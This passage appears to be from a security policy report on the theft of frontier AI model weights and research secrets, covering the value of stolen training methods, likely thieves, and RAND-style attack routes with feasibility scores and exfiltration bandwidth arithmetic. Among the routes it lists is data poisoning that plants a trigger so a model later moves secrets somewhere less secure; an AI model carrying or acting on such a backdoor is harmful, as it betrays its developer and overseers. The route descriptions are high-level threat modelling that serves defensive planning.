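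Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked more directly for companies' private advantages. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Compute explained 80–90% of the best models' performance. Some developers were still far more efficient than others, mostly with smaller models. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much.

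Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, skilled engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers among these advantages, along with secret methods, so a thief could not take all of them by copying a company's research notes. Efficiency also varied by a factor of 41 between the better and worse models of the same developers, which suggests that even a company with good methods does not always get their full benefit.

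The two studies suggest that different research secrets would attract different buyers. A new architecture that works best at enormous scale would mainly interest another leading laboratory, while techniques for training small models efficiently could help a company with a modest number of chips. Better methods alone would not let such a company match the leaders.

### Why a method can be worth more than a model

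Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim that some insights are worth more than any single model because a method can improve many models in turn. A method also saves more as the budget grows, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year.

Suppose, more cautiously, that a rival's training budget triples each year, from $100 million to $300 million and then $900 million. A stolen method that cuts the compute needed by 20% saves $20 million on the first model, $60 million on the second and $180 million on the third, or $260 million in all. Stolen weights that made the first model unnecessary would save $100 million. But if the rival would have found the same method within a year, stealing it saves only the first $20 million.

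The rival needs chips, data and capable engineers to benefit from a stolen secret, and RAND's example of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how much these resources matter. Ho suspects that the technique would have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2, which appeared in 2019. Even a well-equipped thief who learned of it before its inventors described it in 2017 might therefore have had to wait years for a model large enough to benefit.

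A thief can use some secrets with far fewer resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods for post-training, or for getting better answers out of a finished model, can be cheap enough for a small team to apply to a free model. Such a team would not need to do the expensive pre-training itself.

### An early case for guarding secrets

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that laboratories needed strong security for their research secrets years before they needed it for their weights. He thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to produce them. But the laboratories were already working out the methods for much more powerful systems, including new uses of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He forecast that without better security they would leak the key breakthroughs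 to China within 12 to 24 months.

He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, and thought that lead would be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute if they could keep their secrets. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. He assumed that methods improve by a factor of about 3.2 a year, close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four.

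The lead between released models has been much shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average in October 2025, and Epoch AI puts the average at four months since January 2026. Four months of progress amounts to a factor of about 1.5 at Aschenbrenner's rate, or 2.2 at Ho's. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot AI released a model that rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks.

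A short lag weakens Aschenbrenner's estimate of how much theft is worth, because a rival that is a few months behind has much less to gain from it than one that is years behind. It does not prove him wrong, since he expected a long lead only if the laboratories protected their secrets. Leaks would shorten the lag, but so would independent discovery, published research and training on a rival's outputs. Released models also reveal little about the methods laboratories are using internally for the next generation.

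### How long a secret lasts

Rivals can often rediscover a method once they know it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, describes how a small academic team, using only limited public information, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, and some used several times less training compute. Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be important, but OpenAI's rivals could learn that it worked by trying the product.

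Rediscovering a method still takes time and chips. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Many ideas also work in small tests and fail in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. For companies like these, a record of which ideas failed at scale could be as useful as the successful recipe, and they could learn almost nothing about those failures from a released model.

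### More secrets, but for a shorter time

Automated research should increase the number of secrets, though by a smaller proportion than it increases research effort. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's results. Each new improvement also takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ones.

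Automation also puts more of the research in writing. A researcher can run an experiment without explaining the reasons for it, but an AI agent needs instructions, and its sessions can leave a record of what it tried and what happened. OpenAI used such records to measure its agents' success rates. A thief who obtained a laboratory's records might learn why it chose a method and which alternatives failed. Without the records, the thief could have learned this only from the researchers.

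However, AI may also help rivals find the same methods. METR (2026) studied this kind of work on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If that cost stayed constant, halving the training time would take about 70 such steps and cost about $170,000, a small sum for a leading laboratory. But in METR's early trials in July 2026, AI agents could compete with human effort only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000. Agents have improved since then, and results from a very small model that many people have already optimised may not apply to a large laboratory's work.

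A small example shows which effect is stronger. Suppose a laboratory finds one useful method a month, and each remains valuable for six months before rivals discover it or something better replaces it. A thief who copies everything gets six live secrets. The newest has six months left and the oldest almost none, so they last another three months on average and give the thief 18 method-months of advantage. If the laboratory finds r methods a month and each has a shelf life of L months, then:

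Live secrets = r × L

Method-months gained = r × L² / 2

| Case | Methods found per month | Shelf life | Live secrets | Method-months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1 | 6 months | 6 | 18 |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 2 | 6 months | 12 | 36 |
| Rivals speed up somewhat | 2 | 4 months | 8 | 16 |
| Everyone doubles their speed | 2 | 3 months | 6 | 9 |

Shelf life has a stronger effect than the rate of discovery, because it determines both how many secrets there are to steal and how long each one stays useful. When the leader discovers methods twice as fast, the thief gains more method-months only if the shelf life stays above about 4.2 months. In the third case, the thief finds more secrets but gains slightly fewer method-months in total.

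A delay in using a stolen method takes up a larger share of a short shelf life. If the thief needs two months to build the method into its own code, the gain is 8 method-months without automation but only 4 in the third case. In the last case, each month contains twice as much research, so the theft is worth as much as before relative to the pace of the field. As with the uplift from stolen weights, automation makes secrets more valuable if the leader speeds up more than the thief does.

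A count of methods also overstates their combined value. Six methods that each cut the necessary compute by 10% would together cut it by a factor of 1.9 if their effects were independent, and twelve would cut it by a factor of 3.5. But when Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

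Which case applies may depend on access to chips. Epoch AI describes one possibility as a wildcard: laboratories with more compute could widen their lead by running more AI researchers. The leaders' discoveries might then multiply faster than the shelf life of each one shrank, but a thief might lack the chips to use what it stole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model's abilities only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a thief that had reached the limit of its compute would gain nothing from further stolen methods until it acquired more chips.

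Public data do not yet show which effect is stronger. Open-weight models have continued to lag by three to four months, so there is no sign that rivals are catching up much faster or falling far behind. That lag reflects differences in compute as well as methods, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how long their unpublished methods stay secret.

### What the weight file gives away

A weight file largely reveals a model's architecture, so if the next great advance were a new architecture like the transformer, a thief who took the weights might also get the most valuable secret. The file would reveal only half of a discovery about how to balance model size and training data, because it shows the number of parameters but not how much data the developer used.

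Automation may make Banerjee's exception, a model trained on its developer's internal documents, more common. A laboratory has good reason to train its research agents on its own code and experiments, since that is the kind of work it wants them to do. A thief could then question the stolen model about the laboratory's research, though its answers might be incomplete or wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include control over the use of insights as training data in their benchmark for ISL2, the second-lowest of their five levels.

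### Why weights and methods are worth more together

A stolen research model can do more of the thief's work, while stolen methods for running models cheaply let the thief get more work out of the same chips. Tadepalli's model shows why a thief would want both. It assumes that research consists of many tasks, that AI can do a share α of them, and that a shortage of effort on some tasks holds back the whole. With L units of human labour and X units of AI labour, research capacity R is:

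R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

σ measures how easily progress on one task can substitute for progress on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Once α is so large that AI labour would be spread too thinly, people return to some of the automated tasks and R equals L + X.

In an invented example, a thief has 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 200, and its models can do half of the research tasks. This gives it a research capacity of about 270. If stolen weights raise the share of tasks to 80%, capacity rises only to 300, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. If stolen methods triple the AI labour instead, capacity rises to about 380, and the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. If the thief steals both, capacity reaches about 690. The two thefts together add about 410, while their separate gains sum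 to roughly 140.

The example probably understates what the weights alone would contribute, since a better model would also do its old tasks better. It also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of them could hold back the thief in every case.

Having both the weights and the research secrets would also make the secrets easier to use. RAND's condition that the thief needs skilled staff would be less strict if the stolen model could do some of their work. The model could read the stolen logs and adapt the code to the thief's chips. The sooner it finished, the longer the thief could use each secret before it became outdated.

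## Who would steal them, and what could each thief do with them?

A stolen research model and the methods behind it would be worth most to an organisation with thousands of chips and its own AI researchers, such as a rival laboratory or a state that works with one. Other thieves would want the model for a narrower purpose, or to sell to someone who could make full use of it.

| Thief | Aim | Means (RAND class) | Main constraints | Preferred target |
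|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic rival firm | Catch up, save on research | Recruited staff, hired hackers (OC3) | Lawsuits, engineers who change jobs | Methods and records of failed experiments |
| Foreign rival firm | Catch up, save on research | The same, or more with state help (OC3 and above) | Sanctions, loss of foreign customers and suppliers | Methods, and internal models it can use out of sight |
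| Leading intelligence service | Faster national AI research, cyber operations, weapons work | Hackers, agents, intercepted communications (OC4, or OC5 for a top priority) | Diplomatic cost, loss of future access | Internal models together with methods |
| Smaller state | Abilities it cannot develop itself | A modest intelligence service (OC3 to OC4) | Few chips and AI researchers | Weights of a finished model |
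| Criminals | Money, sometimes amusement | Hacking (OC1 to OC3) | Few chips, few buyers | Whatever they can sell or hold to ransom |
| Insiders | Money, conviction, revenge | Legitimate access (OC3) | Prison, traces in access logs | Whatever their job lets them reach |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list industrial espionage organisations under OC3, and a firm acting without government help probably belongs there too. A leading intelligence service can also run a cheap OC3 attack.

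### Rival firms

A company that steals from a domestic competitor has to use the stolen material in a country where the competitor can sue. A court can order the company to hand over its files and make its engineers testify under oath. Its engineers also change jobs and sometimes join the competitor.

A stolen weight file is dangerous to keep under these conditions, because it matches the victim's file number for number and everyone who works with it may learn where it came from. A stolen method is easier to hide. The company's engineers can rewrite it in their own code and say they came up with the idea independently, as rivals often do. A record of failed experiments may be safer still, because it helps a company avoid some dead ends without leaving any sign in its products.

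A domestic firm can also get much of what it wants legally by hiring the rival's researchers, which makes a break-in less tempting. The researchers are not allowed to bring trade secrets with them, but what an experienced researcher remembers is hard to police, particularly when the secret fits into a sentence.

A foreign firm has less to fear from courts in the victim's country, especially if its own country's courts would not enforce their judgments, but it may still depend on foreign customers, investors and chips. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reports that Chinese technology companies fear damage to their reputations and tougher sanctions after the Pentagon put them on a list of firms it links to China's military.

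Developers that publish their weights, as several leading Chinese companies do, would risk detection if they released a stolen model, because the victim could download the file and compare it with its own. To avoid that, they would have to use the stolen model only internally, for example to write code or generate training data for a new model.

### What a state can do that a firm cannot

A government can ignore a foreign lawsuit, and its intelligence services can run a stolen model on machines that no outsider can reach. Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute warns in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) that a hostile nation could use stolen weights to advance its own AI or for military and espionage work. Banerjee adds that a thief who had trained away the model's safeguards could use it for mass surveillance and weapons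 development.

An intelligence service might also steal just to learn how far ahead a rival is. It could learn from a few internal test scores or research logs whether a foreign laboratory was close to automating its research. Its government could act on that knowledge without running a stolen model.

How much a state minds exposure depends on the operation. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, said that Russia and China have many groups that steal commercial secrets or attack infrastructure, and that for these groups it is "not that terrible if they get caught". Only a handful of operations get the people, money and secret techniques of OC5. A state might use a routine operation to steal a chat model's weights, but it might mount a top-priority one for a model that could double the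 pace of its AI research. Its intelligence service would then have more reason to protect its access.

Intelligence services probably lack large AI laboratories, so a state that wanted faster research would have to involve domestic companies. Those companies have the chips and the engineers, but they also have foreign customers and staff who might leak. Each company that receives the model makes the theft more likely to be discovered. A government could reduce the risk by sharing methods without saying where they came from, or by letting selected engineers use the model only in a state data centre.

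### Staying hidden after the theft

A lab cannot use a secret trigger phrase to identify its stolen model if the model runs only inside an intelligence agency. The lab might still learn of the theft from its access logs, a defector or its own government's spies. A rival's sudden progress would be weaker evidence, because the rival could have made the same discovery itself.

Spies can stay hidden for a long time. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds hack, by a group that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to sponsor. Starting in 2019, the group planted a backdoor in software updates that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention. It had access for an estimated 14 months without being detected. In an AI laboratory, that could be long enough to copy several generations of models.

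If discovery would lead the victim to tighten its security, a thief may do better to wait for a more valuable model. Suppose an intelligence service is certain it can steal a model today that is worth 1.2 months of research progress, and expects a later model to be worth 6 months (the gains in the weaker and stronger cases of the earlier worked example). Its chance of stealing the later model is 50% if the victim suspects nothing, but 20% if the victim has discovered an earlier theft.

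- Waiting gains 0.5 × 6 = 3 months on average.
- Stealing now gains 1.2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.2 months if the victim does not notice.
- Stealing now gains 1.2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.4 months if the victim does notice.

With these invented numbers, the service should steal at once only if its chance of discovery is below two-thirds. A service that can stay hidden has no reason to wait and can take each new model as it appears.

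A state that wants to keep its theft secret is also unlikely to sell the stolen model or publish it. A buyer would know about the theft and might be a competitor. Publishing the model would harm the state's diplomatic relations, as Banerjee points out, and would give every other country the same model. A state short of money might still sell a model that it lacked the chips to use, or publish it anonymously to hurt the owner's business. Chaudry lists damage to a developer's reputation among the motives for stealing weights. But a state with large data centres would gain more by keeping the model to itself.

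### Smaller states and criminals

According to Nevo, an OC4 operation is the most that most countries can manage. A smaller state that stole a model this way would have too few chips to automate much research. Several speakers at a 2025 Federation of American Scientists roundtable worried that such thieves, though unable to train a leading model themselves, could turn a stolen one into a weapon. That takes much less hardware than automating research. If the stolen model needed the same equipment as Kimi K3, 80 chips would run ten installations, which might be enough to plan cyberattacks or assist a weapons programme.

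A model stolen to cause serious harm keeps its value longer than one stolen to catch up with a rival. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it hardly matters that the developer has a better one a few months later. This is probably truer of biological weapons than of cyberattacks, because defenders with newer models can find and fix the software flaws that the stolen model would exploit.

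Free models already meet some of these needs. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes findings by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models to do reconnaissance and develop malware.

Criminals mostly want money, though Nevo says amusement is also a surprisingly common motive. One participant at the roundtable observed that criminals already make plenty of money without AI tools, so few need a leading model for their ordinary business. They could demand a ransom for stolen weights or try to sell them. But the buyers who could pay most are large companies and states, and a capable state might prefer to send its own spies.

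A criminal might also sell a research secret, which would not require moving a huge file. But the buyer would have to judge whether the method worked, and testing it at full scale could be expensive. A seller who explained enough to convince the buyer might have given the secret away.

### Insiders

An insider may act alone or for any of the other thieves. Nevo names bribery, extortion and appeals to ideology as ways to recruit one. An employee acting alone might want to found a company, take revenge on a manager, or publish a model because they believe everyone should have it. Most of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 regarded insiders as a significant source of risk.

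A laboratory can trust each of its employees and still face a substantial risk that one of them will steal the weights. Nevo doubts that the head of any leading laboratory has 50 employees whom they trust with 98% confidence not to do so. Even with 50 such people, the chance that none of them would leak the file is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With ten, it would be about 82%. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's.

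An insider who steals weights for pay needs a buyer and wants the theft to stay secret, while one who believes that a model should be public wants to release the weights openly. The laboratory would learn of a public release almost at once, but by then anyone could have downloaded the weights, and the laboratory could not recall them.

### How close are Chinese companies to their government?

If a state shares what it steals with its own companies, a firm with modest resources could benefit from a billion-dollar operation. American officials worry mainly about China doing this, but most of their public accusations are about distillation, not break-ins.

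In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says this was done "likely with Chinese government awareness". This claim is cautious, because a government can know about a practice without ordering it. Anthropic, which has made similar accusations against Chinese laboratories, said it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the campaigns, according to Fox News.

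China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. In Xinhua's account, it did not address whether the government knew what those firms were doing.

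The Pentagon's list of companies that it says support China's military grew to 188 names in June 2026 and now includes Alibaba and Baidu, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026). Both companies reject the label. Alibaba said in a statement printed in Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026) that it was not a military company and had no part in "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian industry. It promised legal action.

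More specific accounts link private firms to state hacking. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of two hacking tools. According to Lee, the group that built them worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. Chinese regulations also require any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report newly discovered software flaws to the government. Nevo says the government passes these to its own hackers.

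The state can therefore draw on the work of private firms. But sharing a stolen model would require an intelligence service to give it to an AI laboratory, and neither the hacking contractor nor the reporting rules are evidence that intelligence services do this.

### Espionage against Chinese laboratories

American agencies have similar reasons to spy on laboratories in China. They would want to know how close DeepSeek or Moonshot AI is to automating its own research, what its unreleased models can do in a cyberattack, and how it gets good results from fewer chips. They also have the means. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and puts the Defense Department's 2020 budget for such operations at $3.7 billion or more. It also cites the director of the FBI, who hinted that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These figures are old and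 measure different things, so they don't show which side is stronger.

An American spy would have less reason to steal finished models, since several Chinese laboratories publish theirs. Unreleased models, training data and experiment records would still be valuable. American companies can also acquire people and methods without theft, by hiring Chinese researchers or buying their employers, though the Chinese government has acted against both.

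Since early 2026 the Chinese authorities have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September they told some of them that their spouses and children would need permission too, even for short trips. Both reports come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The officials had become more worried after Meta bought the AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing ordered Meta to undo. China already had travel controls for university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, according to 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026).

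Since September 15, 2026, a published rule has widened Chinese authorities' power to stop people from leaving the country. They can now bar anyone they suspect of endangering "industrial or technological security" by breaking rules on exports or the technology trade. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links the earlier travel restrictions to fears that Western companies are poaching top talent. In the months before the rule took effect, the United States and China each accused the other of stealing AI capabilities, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

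Travel controls are a plausible defence against espionage. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence (gathering secrets through people) as the most serious threat to research secrets. The study includes limits on researchers' travel among its measures for ISL4 and ISL5. But the controls may also drive people away. Bloomberg suggests ambitious researchers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

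Information can also reach the United States without espionage. InternetUA reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI passed Chinese users' queries to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

The travel controls are evidence of what Beijing fears, but they do not prove that American spies have stolen anything from a Chinese laboratory. A successful operation by either country might stay secret for years.

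### Which motives does automation strengthen?

Automated research gives the strongest new motive for theft to states and laboratories with enough chips to use a stolen research model. Criminals and paid insiders benefit indirectly, because those states and laboratories should be willing to pay more. Intelligence services also have more reason to watch foreign laboratories closely, since a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most of the research.

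Automation may also make a firm more willing to steal weights. The firm could keep a stolen model for internal research and sell a new model developed with it. Because the new model would have different weights, the theft would be much harder to prove by examining the product. The engineers who ran the stolen model would still know about it, but there might be fewer of them if AI agents did most of the work.

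Other motives stay much the same. A small state or terrorist group that wants help with a weapon cares about a model's knowledge of biology or software, whether or not the model can improve AI. Hobbyists will still break in for amusement, and an employee can act on a grievance whether or not the model has become more valuable. The effect on insiders with strong convictions is harder to predict. Some may feel a duty to expose a laboratory they think is gaining too much power, while others may guard its secrets more carefully because they fear who else would use them.

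## By what routes could weights and research secrets be taken?

Hackers, spies and disloyal employees can get at a laboratory's secrets through its software, its staff, its buildings or its suppliers. In 2024 RAND listed 38 routes to model weights, and in 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 routes to research secrets. Most of the routes could be used to steal either, but a thief who wants the weights has to get an enormous file out of the laboratory, while one who wants a training method may only need to hear or read a few sentences.

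### Nine kinds of route

Both studies sort the routes into the same nine categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Routes to weights (2024) | Routes to secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Uses software flaws to make the laboratory's machines obey the attacker | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | Obtains an employee's password, key or login session | 4 | 3 |
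| Undermining access control | Breaks the encryption or login system itself | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing access control | Finds a badly protected copy or a wrongly configured system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific routes | Attacks the software that trains and runs models, or exploits a model's behaviour | 5 | 5 |
| Access to data or networks | Intercepts communications, watches staff, or picks up signals from equipment | 3 | 9 |
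| Physical access | Steals devices, enters buildings, or opens protected hardware | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chains | Goes through the laboratory's suppliers or the outside code it uses | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, threatens, deceives or plants people | 5 | 7 |

RAND listed a route if its researchers found evidence that someone had used it successfully. It also included a few routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work in the future, and a few that several experts knew from operations that never became public. Attackers have used the great majority of the routes, though not necessarily against AI companies.

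Compared with the list for weights, the list for research secrets has fewer conventional hacking routes (10 rather than 15, in the first four rows) and more routes that use surveillance, physical access or human intelligence (25 rather than 15 in total). Some of the difference comes from how the two studies divide routes into entries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 of their routes as inherited from the earlier study, but the two lists do not match item by item. For example, password guessing no longer has its own entry, while seduction now does. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how exposed each target is.

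Software flaws are the most familiar way in. Software makers publish fixes for most known flaws, but a company that is slow to install the fixes remains exposed. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, depending on the type of device or software, which puts them out of reach of an amateur with the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes. A 2017 RAND study found that zero-days stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after an exploit developer discovered them. A leading intelligence service can stockpile zero-days and use each one many times, so a single operation costs it much less than the market price suggests.

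### How likely is each route to work?

For its 2024 study, RAND scored every route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores for routes to weights:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
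| Known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code that the laboratory builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network that is cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Signals that leak from equipment (side channels) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
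| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A route counts as successful here if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores are for an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1, so a score of 5 doesn't mean an attacker has an 80% chance of stealing a model from OpenAI or DeepSeek.

The highest score for amateurs is 3, which only three routes reach: tricking an employee, attacking outdated software, and using credentials left exposed. Thirteen of the 38 routes score at least 4 for criminal syndicates and insiders, 18 do for a standard state operation, and 29 do for a top-priority one. The strongest states could therefore probably use most routes against a company with basic security, including some that take years to prepare, such as training an agent to get a job there.

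Real campaigns chain several routes together, and a rich attacker can also prepare alternatives. Suppose a theft takes three steps, and the attacker has one route for each step with a 60% chance of success. The chance of completing the theft is 0.6³, or about 22%. With two independent routes for every step, the chance of passing each step rises to 84% and the chance of completing the theft to about 59%. Closing one route at every step brings it back down to 22%, but closing both routes at any one step would stop this attacker completely. Defenders rarely know all the alternatives, which is why RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a laboratory against the others.

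RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign state trying to stay hidden. A laboratory's own government might not need to hide. It can send officers into a building or force a supplier to cooperate. RAND expects laboratories to have much more trouble protecting their weights in countries where intelligence services act this way.

### A terabyte and a two-minute conversation

A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out of the building is:

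Transfer time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

| What the thief takes | Approximate size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Code for a training pipeline (50,000 lines) | 2 megabytes | 0.016 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Written training recipe | 2 kilobytes | 0.000016 seconds | 0.016 seconds |

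The recipe is 500 million times smaller than the weights. It is about 330 words long, so one person could read it aloud to another in a little over two minutes.

Because of this difference, a limit on outgoing data helps protect weights but does little to protect the recipe. Suppose the machines that hold the weights can send no more than 1 megabit per second in total, and the laboratory notices the theft after a day. By then the thief has about 11 gigabytes, or 1% of the file, which is far too little to run the model. Under the same limit, the thief could have sent the recipe about five million times that day.

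RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a hardware-enforced limit. An attacker who has taken over a server might be able to switch off a software limit, but a physical device between the server and the network would be harder to defeat.

Setting the limit is difficult when the model has many users, because its answers also have to leave the machine. Lermen's 10,000 research agents, each producing a thousand tokens a second, would send out roughly 320 megabits of text per second at four bytes per token. At that rate, the whole weight file could be sent in about seven hours. A laboratory would therefore need to limit each machine separately instead of the whole data centre. Even then, an attacker who controlled 100 machines with copies of the weights, each limited to 1 megabit per second, could divide the file among them and finish in about 22 hours. The limit therefore works better when fewer machines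 hold the weights.

A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. The same SL4 benchmark prohibits devices near where the laboratory stores its weights.

A limit on outgoing data strict enough to protect research secrets would also block email. A laboratory can instead use software that inspects outgoing messages for confidential documents. This software may catch an employee who attaches such a document, but it is less likely to catch one who describes the idea in new words, and it cannot catch one who remembers the idea and explains it in person.

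### Watching, listening and talking

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six routes that were not in the 2024 study:

- **External surveillance:** watching or listening from outside the building, for example through a window or with a drone.
- **Internal surveillance:** hiding a microphone or camera where researchers discuss their work.
- **Shoulder surfing:** reading someone's screen in person.
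- **Elicitation:** steering an apparently innocent conversation so that an employee gives away a secret without noticing.
- **Former employees:** learning from what people remember, or have kept, after they leave.
- **Data poisoning for exfiltration:** planting material in a model's training data so that the model later moves secrets somewhere less secure when it meets a particular trigger.

Only data poisoning is an attack on a computer system. The others would rarely give an attacker a complete weight file, but they could easily reveal a two-kilobyte recipe. The 2024 list already included eavesdropping, mainly as a way to take some further step, such as learning a password. An attacker who wants a research secret may only need to overhear a conversation.

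There is some evidence that shoulder surfing is easy. In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to get sensitive information by looking at what was in plain view. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them in less than 15 minutes. However, the experiment covered sensitive information in general, and a stranger looking for research secrets in an AI laboratory would have to see the right screen at the right moment and understand what was on it.

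The workshop participants ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat to research secrets. It can involve recruiting a spy, but employees can also reveal secrets by accident in casual conversation, in conference talks or on social occasions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this a major risk that technical controls alone cannot address. Researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. They also work at home, in shared offices and while travelling, where a stranger can get close to them or their laptops more easily than in a guarded building.

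The deliberate methods are bribery, extortion, seduction and getting an agent hired. A foreign state can also pressure the company itself, for example by investing in it and later using that stake to demand access. Some of these methods take a great deal of time and money. An agent must first become a strong candidate to join a leading research team, though an intelligence service may already have suitable people it trained for other purposes.

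An agent or a bribed employee is more useful to someone who wants research secrets than to someone who wants weights, because a researcher who knows a training method can simply describe it. Compartmentalization limits how much each recruit can reveal.

### Mistakes that let amateurs in

Experts in the 2026 study judged several routes feasible even for OC1, the weakest class of attacker. These routes included exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and attacks through outside software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that they work mainly because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill.

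Such mistakes are common. Figures from RAND's earlier study suggest that 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the code-sharing service GitHub contain an unprotected key or password. At that rate, a team that saved 200 changes a day would expose about one secret daily. A leading laboratory is probably more careful than the average GitHub user, and many of its changes go to private storage. But attackers can search for exposed keys automatically, and they need only one that still works.

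The new ratings put the threat from amateurs higher than the old ones did. In 2024, RAND gave all five human intelligence routes a score of 1 for both OC1 and OC2. The 2026 participants rated threats that exploit people and poor procedures as highly feasible for attackers of every class. This may be because the two sets of ratings cover different targets. An amateur could not afford to bribe an engineer to copy a weight file, but could talk to one at a conference.

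### Through the suppliers

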